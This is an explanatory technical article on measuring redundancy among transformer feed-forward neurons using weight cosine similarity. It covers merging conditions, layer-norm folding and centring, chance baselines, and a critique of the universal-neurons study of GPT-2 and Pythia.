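# Measuring how similar two transformer neurons are: weight cosines and what they show about redundancy

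## What a transformer neuron is and what makes two neurons duplicates

Large language models such as GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, which are stacks of layers that take in text split into word fragments called tokens and give a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (also called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which works on each token separately. The feed-forward parts contain the model's neurons. GPT2-medium, a small model by present standards, has 98,304 of them, according to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024).

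How many of those neurons do something that no other neuron does? One quick way to investigate is to treat the weights of two neurons as vectors and measure the angle between them. This requires knowing what a neuron is, which is easy to define, and what counts as a duplicate, which is harder to define precisely.

### One neuron, from input to output

For every token, the model keeps a running vector. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes layers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it. A layer reads by taking dot products with the stream and writes by adding a vector to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A feed-forward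 layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

In the GPT-2 and Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream after a normalising step, W_in and W_out are learned matrices, b_in and b_out are learned biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Neuron j consists of row j of W_in (its input weights, w_in), entry j of b_in (its bias, b) and column j of W_out (its output weights, w_out). It computes a pre-activation, z = w_in · x + b, turns that into an activation, a = σ(z), and adds a times w_out to the stream. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all neurons, plus b_out.

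So the input weights and the bias determine when a neuron fires, and the output weights determine what happens when it does. (Many newer models, Llama among them, use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors instead of one and need a treatment of their own.)

The simplest common choice of σ is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) defined in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* as zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. For z = 2, ReLU gives 2 and GELU gives 1.95. For z = −1, ReLU gives 0 and GELU gives −0.16. The two functions nearly agree far from zero. Near zero, GELU is a smooth curve where ReLU has a sharp corner, and it dips slightly below the axis for negative z.

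### Cosine and correlation

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the cosine is exactly 1 even though the second vector is twice as long, because cosine ignores length. Perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

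Any two neurons have two cosines, one between their input weights and one between their output weights. Researchers usually preprocess the weights before computing them. The cosine between a single neuron's own input and output weights does not measure redundancy.

Measuring activation correlation takes data as well as weights. You run the model over a large body of text, record each neuron's activation at every token, and compute the Pearson correlation of the two lists. Gurnee and colleagues did this over 100 million tokens, pairing neurons from separately trained models, but the formula works equally well for two neurons in the same model. For example, if one neuron's activations over four tokens are 0, 0, 0, 4 and another's are 0, 0, 4, 4, they agree on three of the four tokens and their correlation is 0.58. If the second list were 0, 0, 0, 8, the correlation would be 1.

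Pearson correlation is the cosine between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's average from its entries. Here it is applied to the neurons' recorded behaviour, whereas the weight cosine is applied to their weights.

### When one neuron can do the work of two

Take two neurons in the same layer, P and Q, with identical input weights and identical biases. They see the same x, so they have the same pre-activation on every token, and the same activation a. Write p and q for their output weights. What they jointly add to the stream is

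a p + a q = a (p + q)

A single neuron with the same input weights and bias, and with output weights p + q, adds exactly what the two original neurons add together. This holds for any activation function σ and any p and q. If p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), the merged neuron writes along (1, 1). If q = −p, the merged neuron writes nothing, so the model can drop both original neurons.

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) proves a version based on activations. If two neurons in a layer have equal activations on every input in some set, then deleting one and adding its outgoing weights to the other's leaves the network's output unchanged on that set. This condition is looser because the weights need not match, but the guarantee covers only the inputs in the set. When the input weights and biases are identical, the output is unchanged on every possible input.

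With ReLU, two neurons can merge even if their input weights and biases differ in scale. Multiplying a number by a positive factor before ReLU gives the same result as multiplying it after. So if Q's input weights and bias are both α times P's, for some positive α, then Q's activation is always α times P's, and the pair merges into one neuron with output weights p + αq. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses a version of this identity without biases to explain why two ReLU neurons whose input weights have a cosine of 1 can count as one.

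If neurons have biases, their input cosine is not enough to show that they are duplicates. For example, two ReLU neurons that both read a single number x with weight 1, but have biases of 0 and −2, have an input cosine of 1. The first starts firing when x passes 0 and the second when x passes 2. The graph of their sum therefore bends at both points, so a single ReLU neuron, which bends at only one, cannot replace them.

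GELU neurons whose input weights point the same way but differ in length also cannot be merged exactly. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) proves that 1 is the only factor that can be moved from inside GELU to outside it. The error is easy to see near zero: GELU(2) is 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is 1.68. For larger inputs it shrinks, and GELU(8) differs from twice GELU(4) by less than a thousandth. The paper also estimates the typical size of the error when pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution. For a large scaling factor α, it approaches 0.127 times α. GELU's own output on such inputs has a root-mean-square size of about 0.65 (calculated by direct integration, not taken from the paper), so the error is roughly a fifth of the scaled output. The neurons are therefore related but not exact duplicates. *Neuron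 Merging* (2020) requires ReLU for this reason, because its compression method depends on pulling a scaling factor out of the activation function.

### Four kinds of pair

Suppose two neurons match on the input side if they have equal input weights and equal biases, and match on the output side if their output weights point in the same direction.

When both the input and output weights match, the two neurons fire together and push the residual stream in the same direction. They are literal duplicates, and one neuron with output weights twice as long could replace them. Gurnee and colleagues found the idea of such pairs puzzling, because a model would be using two neurons for a job that one could do.

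Two neurons with matching input weights but different output weights fire together and have different effects. For example, both might fire on the word "an", with one raising the probability of words beginning with a vowel and the other lowering the probability of "the". Someone labelling neurons by their effects would label these two differently, but a single neuron with both effects can replace them exactly. A low cosine between output weights is therefore no evidence that a pair needs two neurons.

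When only the output weights match, two different triggers produce the same effect. Suppose P reads the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream and Q reads the second, both through ReLU with zero bias, and both write the same vector. On the input (3, −2), only P fires, with activation 3. On (−2, 3), only Q fires, also with activation 3. A single replacement neuron that reads the sum of the coordinates has activation 1 on each input. Tripling its output weights corrects both results, but on (3, 3) it then contributes 18 times the shared vector, while the original pair contributes 6 times. *Adaptive Neuron Apoptosis for Accelerating Deep Learning on Large Scale Systems* (2016) states that no single ReLU neuron can closely approximate the sum of two arbitrary ReLU neurons. It does allow sigmoid neurons, whose activation follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, to be merged when their outgoing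 weights are similar, but the merge is only approximate and has a larger worst-case error than merging neurons with similar incoming weights.

The one exception is when two ReLU neurons are positive on every input that occurs. Both are then linear on those inputs, so their sum is too, and one neuron can compute it. But this depends on the data, and the output cosine would not show it.

When neither side matches, the weights give no reason to merge the neurons, but they don't rule it out. The input weights of P and Q have a cosine of 0, but suppose the two coordinates they read are always equal in real text. P and Q then have identical activations on every token, so by the result of Ashok and colleagues they can be merged without loss on that text.

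### Three things "duplicate" can mean

As that last pair shows, "duplicate" is ambiguous. People use it for neurons with the same weights, neurons with the same activations, and pairs in which one neuron could replace the other. Ashok and colleagues call similarity of weights "syntactic" and similarity of behaviour "semantic", and they prefer the semantic kind as more general. Equal input weights and biases guarantee equal activations, and equal activations within a layer guarantee that one neuron can replace two, at least on the inputs examined. However, neurons with different weights can have equal activations, and one neuron can sometimes replace two whose activations differ.

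In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe six replaceable neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of six layers, that together promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off every other neuron in those layers except four that matter on a wide range of prompts, then removed the six in every possible combination. They measured how far the model's prediction moved from its normal prediction using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one missing, and 4.56 with all six gone.

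Removing even the strongest neuron did little harm, yet keeping only that neuron brought the divergence down to 0.68, much lower than the small effect of its removal would suggest. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The six neurons sit in different layers, so no two of them receive the same input vector and the merging identity does not apply to them. The result does not require their weights to be similar. The test covered only 100 prompts, all chosen because the group as a whole mattered on them. Not every group is this redundant. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

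Results like these are one reason to care about duplicates. Researchers often study what a neuron does by ablating it, which means switching it off and seeing what changes. If nothing changes, the neuron may be useless, or another neuron may be compensating for it, and ablation alone can't distinguish these cases. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same concern about neurons that respond to the previous token, because several paths through the model could deliver the same information.

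Duplicates also matter for counting neurons. Gurnee and colleagues hoped that neurons recurring across separately trained models might give a rough idea of how many independently meaningful neurons there are, and ten copies of one detector would inflate that count. Identifying duplicates has become more pressing since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that break activations into more interpretable parts, and many researchers had turned to them in place of neurons. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. If some of those neurons are duplicates, the number of distinct components is smaller.

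The oldest and most practical reason to look for duplicate neurons is compression. A network with fewer neurons takes less compute to run and, as Ashok and colleagues show, is easier to verify formally. Recent methods tend to compare neurons by their behaviour. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges two neurons in a layer when the cosine of their mean-centred activations passes a threshold and they switch on and off together on nearly all of a batch of samples, then adjusts the next layer's bias to compensate for the error. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) fits new input weights for the surviving neuron by regression on recorded activations, and merges the outgoing weights. Both methods have to run the network on data first, whereas comparing weights requires only the model file,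 which is most of its appeal.

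## Computing the cosine between neurons' weights

The model file contains everything needed to compare neurons' weights, but cosines between the rows of W_in don't mean much until the rows are corrected for two things. A neuron's response depends partly on the normalising step just before the layer, which its row doesn't include, and part of the row has no effect on the response.

### Preparing the weights

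The normalising step in GPT-2 and Pythia is layer normalisation. Call the raw residual stream r. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of r's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, giving a vector n. It then multiplies each entry of n by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. A neuron's pre-activation is therefore

w_in · (γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (γ ⊙ w_in) · n + (b + w_in · β)

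where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The right-hand side is the same number, with the scale moved into the weights and the shift moved into the bias. Researchers call this folding. For a whole layer, the new matrix is W_in diag(γ) and the new bias is b_in + W_in β, which are the formulas Gurnee and colleagues used.

Folding is needed because the split between γ and W_in is arbitrary. If you double the first entry of γ and of β and halve the first column of W_in, the model computes the same function, but the cosines between the rows of W_in change. *further comments*, a documentation page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, advises never thinking of γ and W_in as separate objects.

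The next step is to centre each folded weight vector by subtracting the mean of its entries from every entry. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), which has no effect on the neuron's pre-activation because the entries of n always sum to zero.

The same applies to output weights. If a neuron adds 5 to every entry of the stream, the mean rises by 5, and the next layer normalisation subtracts it again. Everything downstream reads through a layer normalisation, including the final step that produces the predictions, so this part of the output never has any effect. You remove it by subtracting the mean from each neuron's output weights. (Llama and many other models with gated neurons normalise without subtracting the mean, so centring is wrong for them.)

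On the input side, the correct order is to scale first and then centre, as Wang (2026) derives in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. If centring comes first, scaling shifts the mean away from zero again. Folding can't absorb the division by the standard deviation, which varies from token to token. This is harmless within a layer, because every neuron's reading at a token is divided by the same number.

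Output weights have no single γ to fold in, because each later layer has its own, so they are left unscaled. The cosine between two neurons' output weights therefore treats all coordinates of the residual stream alike, even if later layers amplify some far more than others.

Gurnee and colleagues say these steps are meant to give cosines a mean of 0, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) gives the same reason. However, centring doesn't guarantee a mean of 0. A line of algebra (not in either paper) shows that the average cosine over all pairs, including each neuron paired with itself, equals the squared length of the average unit weight vector. Centring removes only one direction from that average, so the average cosine stays above zero if the weight vectors tend to point the same way along some other direction.

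Preprocessing the weights can change results noticeably. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that preprocessing substantially changes a standard weight-based score for attention heads. This step is also easy to skip by accident. TransformerLens's older interface folded and centred the weights by default, but the interface it recommends from version 3.0 leaves them as they come from the model file unless you switch on a compatibility mode. The same analysis script can therefore produce different cosines depending on which interface loads the model.

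### A three-dimensional example

Take a stream with three dimensions, a scale γ = (4, 1, 1), no shift, and two neurons P and Q with these input weights:

| Step | P | Q | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stored | (1, 2, 2) | (−1, 2, 2) | 0.78 |
| After folding in the scale | (4, 2, 2) | (−4, 2, 2) | −0.33 |
| After centring | (4/3, −2/3, −2/3) | (−4, 2, 2) | −1 |

P and Q read in opposite directions, even though their stored weights make them look like near-duplicates. We can check this with the stream (3, 0, 0). Subtracting the mean gives (2, −1, −1), and applying the scale gives (8, −1, −1). P's stored weights then give 8 − 2 − 2 = 4 and Q's give −8 − 2 − 2 = −12, before dividing both by the same standard deviation. The fully processed weights give the same two values directly from (3, 0, 0).

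If you centred the stored weights without folding in the scale, the cosine would be +1, so the scale alone determines whether these neurons look identical or opposite. Using only three dimensions exaggerates the effect, because centred vectors then all lie in a plane. Reversals this complete will be rare in a model with hundreds of dimensions.

### Finding each neuron's nearest neighbour

Once every vector is divided by its length, the dot product of two vectors is their cosine. If the rows of U are the unit input vectors, then U Uᵀ contains the cosine between every pair of neurons' input weights. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so U has 36,864 rows and there are about 680 million distinct pairs. GPT-2 medium has 4.8 billion pairs, and its full U Uᵀ would take up 39 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

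You never need to hold the full matrix of cosines in memory at once. Wang multiplies one layer's vectors by another's, extracts what is needed, and moves on to the next pair of layers. In GPT-2 small, each block contains 9.4 million cosines and takes up 38 megabytes. To find nearest neighbours, you keep two numbers per neuron: the highest cosine so far and the index of the neuron it came from. You exclude each neuron's cosine with itself, which is always 1. Then you repeat the search with the output weights. None of this takes long. Wang scored 633 million pairs of components in GPT-2 small, nearly all of them pairs of neurons, in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. That is slightly fewer pairs than a search over the input or output weights alone covers.

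This gives every neuron a nearest neighbour on each side, and the cosine between the two. B can be A's nearest neighbour while B's own nearest neighbour is C. Counting the neurons with high cosines can overstate how many you could remove, because one neuron from each group of copies has to stay. If two neurons are identical, both have a perfect match but you could remove only one, and if ten are identical, you could remove nine. To count removable neurons, you have to group the matches into clusters.

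### Same layer or whole model

Only neurons in the same layer receive the same input vector. A neuron in layer 5 and a neuron in layer 8 can have identical folded weights and biases but quite different activations on the same token, so a search for neurons to merge should compare neurons within a layer.

A search over the whole model can instead help show whether similar detectors appear at several depths. But it gives each neuron many more candidates, which raises the best match expected by chance alone.

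### Signed or absolute cosine

Using absolute values is a mistake when looking for duplicates, because it treats a cosine of −0.9 as just as close a match as 0.9. For example, two ReLU neurons with opposite input weights and zero biases never fire on the same token.

Gurnee and colleagues found two neurons in the last two layers of a GPT-2 medium model whose output weights have a cosine of −0.886. When they fixed the neurons at higher activations, one spread the model's predictions over more tokens and the other concentrated them on fewer. Taking the absolute value of the cosine would make this pair look very similar, even though the two neurons have opposite effects.

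Negating both a neuron's input weights and its output weights does not produce a copy of it. Let P have input weights w and output weights p, let Q have −w and −p, and let both biases be zero. If z is the dot product of w with the input, then with ReLU their joint output is ReLU(z)p − ReLU(−z)p, which equals z p. With GELU it is also exactly z p, because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1. Together the two neurons compute a linear function of the input, which neither can do alone. (This calculation is not from a published source.) A search for duplicates should use signed cosines, and strongly negative pairs are worth listing separately.

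### What the cosine leaves out

The folded weights make it possible to say exactly how the bias and the length of the input weights, which cosine ignores, affect when a neuron fires. Since n has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its length is always √d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream (ignoring a tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero). The pre-activation is therefore positive when the cosine between the neuron's input weights and n exceeds

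−b / (‖w‖ √d)

where b and w are the folded bias and the folded, centred weights, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. In GPT-2 small, √d is 27.7. A neuron with weights of length 2 and a bias of −10 has a positive pre-activation once its cosine with n passes 0.18. Another neuron with identical weights and a bias of −20 needs a cosine of 0.36. In a space where random directions usually have cosines within 0.1 of zero, that is a large gap, and the second neuron could fire on a small fraction of the tokens that trigger the first. Yet their input cosine is 1.

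Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that recur across separately trained models tend to have unusually long weight vectors and strongly negative biases. A comparison of two neurons with a high cosine should therefore also include their activation thresholds and weight lengths. Two ReLU neurons whose weights point the same way can be merged if their thresholds match, but GELU neurons must also have weights of equal length.

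### Two separate partners or one partner on both sides

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the distribution of nearest-neighbour cosines for each model they compared, once for input weights and once for output weights. This is the simplest way to present the results, but it can make neurons look more duplicated than they are, because a neuron's nearest neighbour by input weights may not be its nearest neighbour by output weights.

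For example, suppose neuron A has an input cosine of 0.9 with neuron B and an output cosine of 0.9 with neuron C. A then appears at 0.9 in both distributions. But if A's output cosine with B is 0.1 and its input cosine with C is 0.05, neither B nor C is close to a copy of A.

You can avoid this by scoring each pair by the lower of its two cosines, then taking each neuron's highest score across all pairs as its two-sided score. In the example, B scores 0.1 and C scores 0.05, so A's two-sided score is 0.1. This score can't exceed either of the neuron's separate maxima, so low values in the separate distributions are reliable evidence against literal duplicates. If a neuron's values are high in both distributions, you still have to check whether they come from the same partner.

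Neurons in a layer can be merged based on their input weights alone, so a search that also requires matching output weights would miss some that the model could do without. Mergeable neurons can be found by comparing input weights and then checking biases and vector lengths. Finding literal duplicates requires a match in both input and output weights. Comparing output weights alone is useful for grouping neurons by their direct effects.

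### How high a cosine chance alone can produce

If weight vectors pointed in independent, uniformly random directions, the cosine between two of them would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates in each vector. The standard deviation would be 0.036 for GPT-2 small and 0.031 for GPT-2 medium. This follows because we can scale both vectors to length 1 and rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, without changing the cosine. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each coordinate has mean 0 and its square averages 1/d. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that the angles between such vectors approach a normal distribution around 90 degrees as the number of dimensions grows.

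A nearest neighbour is the best of many tries, though, so it should be well above a typical cosine. With N candidates, the expected number with a cosine above t is at most about N exp(−d t²/2). Setting this to 1 and solving for t gives

t ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

The formula gives 0.17 for GPT-2 small (d = 768, N = 36,864) and 0.15 for GPT-2 medium (d = 1,024, N = 98,304). These values are slightly too high because the exponential overstates the tail of the normal distribution. With the normal distribution itself, the median of the largest of N cosines is about 0.15 for GPT-2 small and 0.14 for GPT-2 medium. These figures, and the others in this part without a named source, are direct calculations.

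Several choices from earlier shift this baseline:

| Comparison in GPT-2 small | Typical best match by chance |
|---|---|
| One neuron against its own layer | 0.13 |
| One neuron against the whole model | 0.15 |
| The same, with absolute cosines | 0.15 |
| The same, signed, with one partner matching on both sides | 0.09 |
| The single closest pair in the whole model | 0.21 |

Using absolute values raises the unrounded baseline by only about 0.006, because it only doubles the number of chances for a high cosine, and the baseline grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Requiring a match on both the input and output sides has a much larger effect. It lowers the baseline, because the same partner must match by chance on both sides. This two-sided baseline assumes that a neuron's input and output directions are independent.

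The cosine expected for the closest pair in a random model comes from a result by Cai and colleagues on the smallest angle among n random vectors. It is higher than the 0.15 expected for a single neuron's best match because it is the highest among 680 million pairs. Comparing a model's most similar pair with 0.15 would therefore make even a random model seem to contain a real match.

### Why trained weights need a different baseline

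These numbers are only right if weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, but training concentrates them in some directions. Vectors concentrated in the same few dimensions have cosines farther from zero, both positive and negative, even if no two neurons have anything special in common.

Suppose that in a 768-dimensional stream, half of a typical weight vector's squared length lies in 20 dimensions and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 748, with the vectors otherwise random. The standard deviation of the cosine is then about 0.11, as if the space had around 80 dimensions, instead of the 0.036 given by the simple formula. A typical neuron's best match among 36,864 rises from 0.15 to about 0.4. Someone using the simple formula would mistakenly conclude that nearly every neuron has a meaningful near neighbour.

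Wang's results show that real weights are far from evenly spread. He compared the output weights of each neuron in GPT-2 small with the input weights of every neuron in later layers. He was looking for neurons that feed each other, not for duplicates, but the number of matches expected by chance is calculated the same way. Of 623 million pairs, 140,927 had an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, while random directions would give about 14.

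Crowding may explain some of that excess, but not necessarily all of it. Wang takes pairs with absolute cosines of at least 0.5 to be really connected, because their activations had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. A baseline of random directions can't separate crowding from real connections. Cai and colleagues suggest using the smallest angle to test whether data are spread evenly in all directions. The smallest angle corresponds to the maximum cosine, so a high maximum cosine shows only that the data are not spread evenly.

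A better baseline has the same covariance as the trained weights, and so the same amount of variation along every direction, but no special pairs of neurons. Multiplying the matrix U of a layer's unit weight vectors on the left by a matrix of independent random normal numbers gives such a baseline. Each row of the result is a random mixture of all the layer's neurons, and it behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with the same average squares and products of coordinates as the original rows. Once the mixtures are normalised, the same nearest-neighbour search can be run on them and the two distributions compared. Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of random mixing as a baseline for activation correlations, and it applies directly to weights. If the search covers the whole model, each layer should be mixed separately, since different layers can favour different directions.

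This baseline is slightly conservative. A large group of true duplicates adds variance along its own direction, and the mixtures also pick up that variance, which makes them slightly more similar to each other than they would be without the duplicates.

Wang uses another correction for attention heads, scoring each pair against the median and spread of scores observed for pairs of the same kind. This works well for finding exceptional pairs, but it can't measure how similar neurons are overall. If every neuron had a fairly close neighbour, that would look normal under this scoring.

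The choice of baseline matters most for moderate cosines. In a space this large, no plausible amount of crowding would give many pairs a cosine of 0.99 by chance. A cosine of 0.4 is harder to interpret because it would be extremely unlikely between random directions in GPT-2 small but common in the hypothetical case above.

### What to report

Anyone publishing a comparison of this kind should state:

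- the model and checkpoint, the number of dimensions in the stream, and the number of candidates each neuron had
- whether they folded in the layer-norm scale and centred the weights, and with which software version and settings
- whether they searched within layers or across the whole model
- whether the cosines are signed or absolute
- whether the match is on input weights, output weights or both, and if both, whether the partner had to be the same neuron
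- how the biases and vector lengths compare in the closest pairs
- the baseline, including whether it matches the covariance of the trained weights and went through the same search
- whether the totals count neurons with a match, pairs, or neurons that the model could lose

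## What the comparison found in GPT-2 and Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether models that start from different random weights end up with the same neurons. While sorting the neurons that recurred across models, they kept finding several in one model that seemed to have the same function, so they compared the weights to see whether these neurons were copies.

### Matching neurons across separately trained models

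The study mainly used replications of GPT-2, five small and five medium, which a Stanford group had trained on the same web text from different random seeds. For each size, it labelled the models a to e and searched b, c, d and e for counterparts of a's neurons. It also ran the comparison on Pythia-160M, a small model from a different family.

The researchers correlated the activations of every neuron in model a with those of every neuron in the other models, using 100 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of varied text. They left out padding, line breaks and the token that marks the beginning of a sequence.

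Storing all the activations of two GPT-2 medium models would take about 79 terabytes at four bytes per number. (The paper gives 36 petabytes, which seems to be about 500 times too high.) There is no need to store them, because the correlation of two lists x and y of length n can be written as

ρ = (Σxy − n x̄ȳ) / (√(Σx² − n x̄²) √(Σy² − n ȳ²))

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. You only need running totals of x, y, x², y² and xy, so you can discard each batch of activations after adding it in.

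To allow for chance matches, Gurnee and colleagues also correlated each neuron in model a with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer of the other model. If a neuron matches one of these mixtures as well as it matches any real neuron, the two layers carry similar information but may not divide it among neurons in the same way.

The excess correlation of neuron i is

ϱᵢ = average over models b to e of [ max ρ(i, j) − max ρ̄(i, j) ]

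where ρ(i, j) is its correlation with real neuron j, ρ̄(i, j) is its correlation with mixture j, and each maximum runs over all j in the model. A neuron whose best matches average 0.85 and whose best mixtures average 0.25 has an excess of 0.60. If those averages are 0.70 and 0.30, the excess is 0.40.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, and they acknowledge that no principle picks out that value. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons pass, which they give as 1.23% (the division comes to 1.27%). The results for all three models, with the settings that matter later, are:

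| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Dimensions in the stream | 768 | 1,024 | 768 |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 98,304 | 36,864 |
| Training text | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | the Pile |
| Dropout (share of values randomly zeroed in training) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Universal neurons | 4.16% | 1.23% | 1.26% |

GPT-2 small's 4.16% is about 1,530 neurons, so it has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium even in absolute number.

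Neurons that had a good match in one model usually had one in all of them. On average, a neuron's correlation with its best match was only 0.049 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. For universal neurons, the difference was 0.105. The best match also tended to be at a similar depth.

### Neurons that look like copies

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test puts a yes-or-no label on every token, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label accounts for:

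1 − [(1 − β) Var(v | no) + β Var(v | yes)] / Var(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation and β is the fraction of tokens labelled yes. Suppose a neuron's activations over four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 4. A label that is yes for only the fourth token scores 1, because the activations don't vary within either group. A label that is yes for the third and fourth tokens scores 1/3.

The neurons in the most common family each fire on one particular word or word piece. Gurnee and colleagues call these unigram neurons. Most are in the first two layers, and there are often many for the same word.

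These neurons were less alike than their labels suggest. A common word can correspond to four different tokens in GPT-2, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space comes before it. A token such as "an" can also be a whole word, the start of a longer one ("anagram") or the middle of one ("Gigantism"). Gurnee and colleagues split the activations by these cases and found that some neurons for the same word responded to them differently. They suggest that a token's embedding can't hold all the information the model needs about it, and that early neurons supply the rest. If so, several neurons for one word could each add different information.

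*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons in the first layer have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, GPT-2 medium has at least one universal neuron that fires most strongly on the letter by itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Some letters have several such neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues also counted 105 neurons tied to the beginning-of-sequence token. They describe these neurons as universal even though they excluded that token when computing correlations, so the neurons must also behave somewhat alike on other tokens.

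Gurnee and colleagues also found other groups of neurons that act on the same output tokens, some promoting them and others suppressing them. In its last step, the model compares the residual stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix of these vectors shows how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each score. One neuron in GPT-2 medium, for example, raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Promoting neurons become more common after about the middle of the model, but suppressing neurons outnumber them at the very end.

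Neurons that suppress years fire far more often when the next token is a year. A neuron that promotes years and one that suppresses them can therefore fire in the same places with opposite effects. Grouping neurons by topic would put the two together, even though neither could replace the other.

All of these groups rest on labels and inspection. Gurnee and colleagues correlated neurons across models, but they don't report correlations between the neurons within a group, and a shared label leaves a lot of room for difference. If a label accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two neurons, and both fire more when it applies, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. (This follows from splitting each activation into the part that the label predicts and a remainder. It isn't a published result.)

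Two neurons that appear to respond to the same topic can differ greatly in how selective they are. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared two neurons that fire on JavaScript in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. Only one of them has counterparts in other models. They used each neuron's activations to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages, and scored the selections with F1, which is 1 when a selection contains every JavaScript function and nothing else. The neuron with counterparts scored 0.98. The other scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random selection, and seemed to respond to web code more broadly.

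### The weight test

Gurnee and colleagues had noticed apparent copies among the universal neurons. They extended the search to other neurons by plotting each neuron's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour, for input and for output weights, in one GPT-2 small model, one GPT-2 medium model and Pythia-160M. The plots show universal neurons in a different colour.

Very few neurons were literal duplicates. Universal neurons had much closer neighbours than other neurons did, and GPT-2 small had more similarity between weights than the other two models.

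The paper describes literal duplicates as "very few" based on a plot, but it gives no count and no cosine threshold for what qualifies as a duplicate, so the phrase could mean a handful or a few hundred. It also doesn't say whether a neuron's neighbour had to come from the same layer, and it describes no chance baseline for the weights like the one it used for activations.

The finding about literal duplicates holds up fairly well despite these gaps. A duplicate has a neighbour with a cosine close to 1 for both input and output weights, which stands out against any plausible baseline. Searching the whole model or searching within each layer would both cover duplicates in the same layer. The within-layer search would miss only similar neurons in other layers, which receive different inputs anyway.

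The test is weaker evidence of how many neurons the model could do without. Two neurons could be merged if their input weights and biases match, but such pairs would stand out only in the plot for input weights, which doesn't show the biases. There could therefore be more mergeable pairs than literal duplicates, and Gurnee and colleagues report neither number.

The difference between universal and other neurons is harder to interpret because universal neurons aren't spread evenly across layers. Those that respond to single words, for instance, are mostly in the first two. If the weights in those layers are concentrated in fewer directions, every neuron there will have closer neighbours, universal or not. Comparing universal neurons only with others in the same layer would control for this. Gurnee and colleagues did that for several other properties, including bias and weight length, but they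 don't describe doing it for nearest-neighbour cosines.

If the difference is real, between 1% and 4% of the neurons account for most of the similarity. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that duplication may be a small effect overall. They also take the shortage of exact duplicates as evidence that apparent copies either respond differently to rarer inputs or average out one another's errors.

Firing on the same token doesn't require similar weights, and the beginning-of-sequence neurons make this easy to see. That token always comes first, with nothing before it, so in a given layer the stream at its position is the same for every text. A neuron fires there if its input weights point far enough towards that one vector. Suppose two neurons' input weights each have a cosine of 0.5 with it and are otherwise random. Their cosine with each other is then only about 0.25, the product of the two. (This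 is a direct calculation, and Gurnee and colleagues don't report how similar the weights of the 105 neurons are.)

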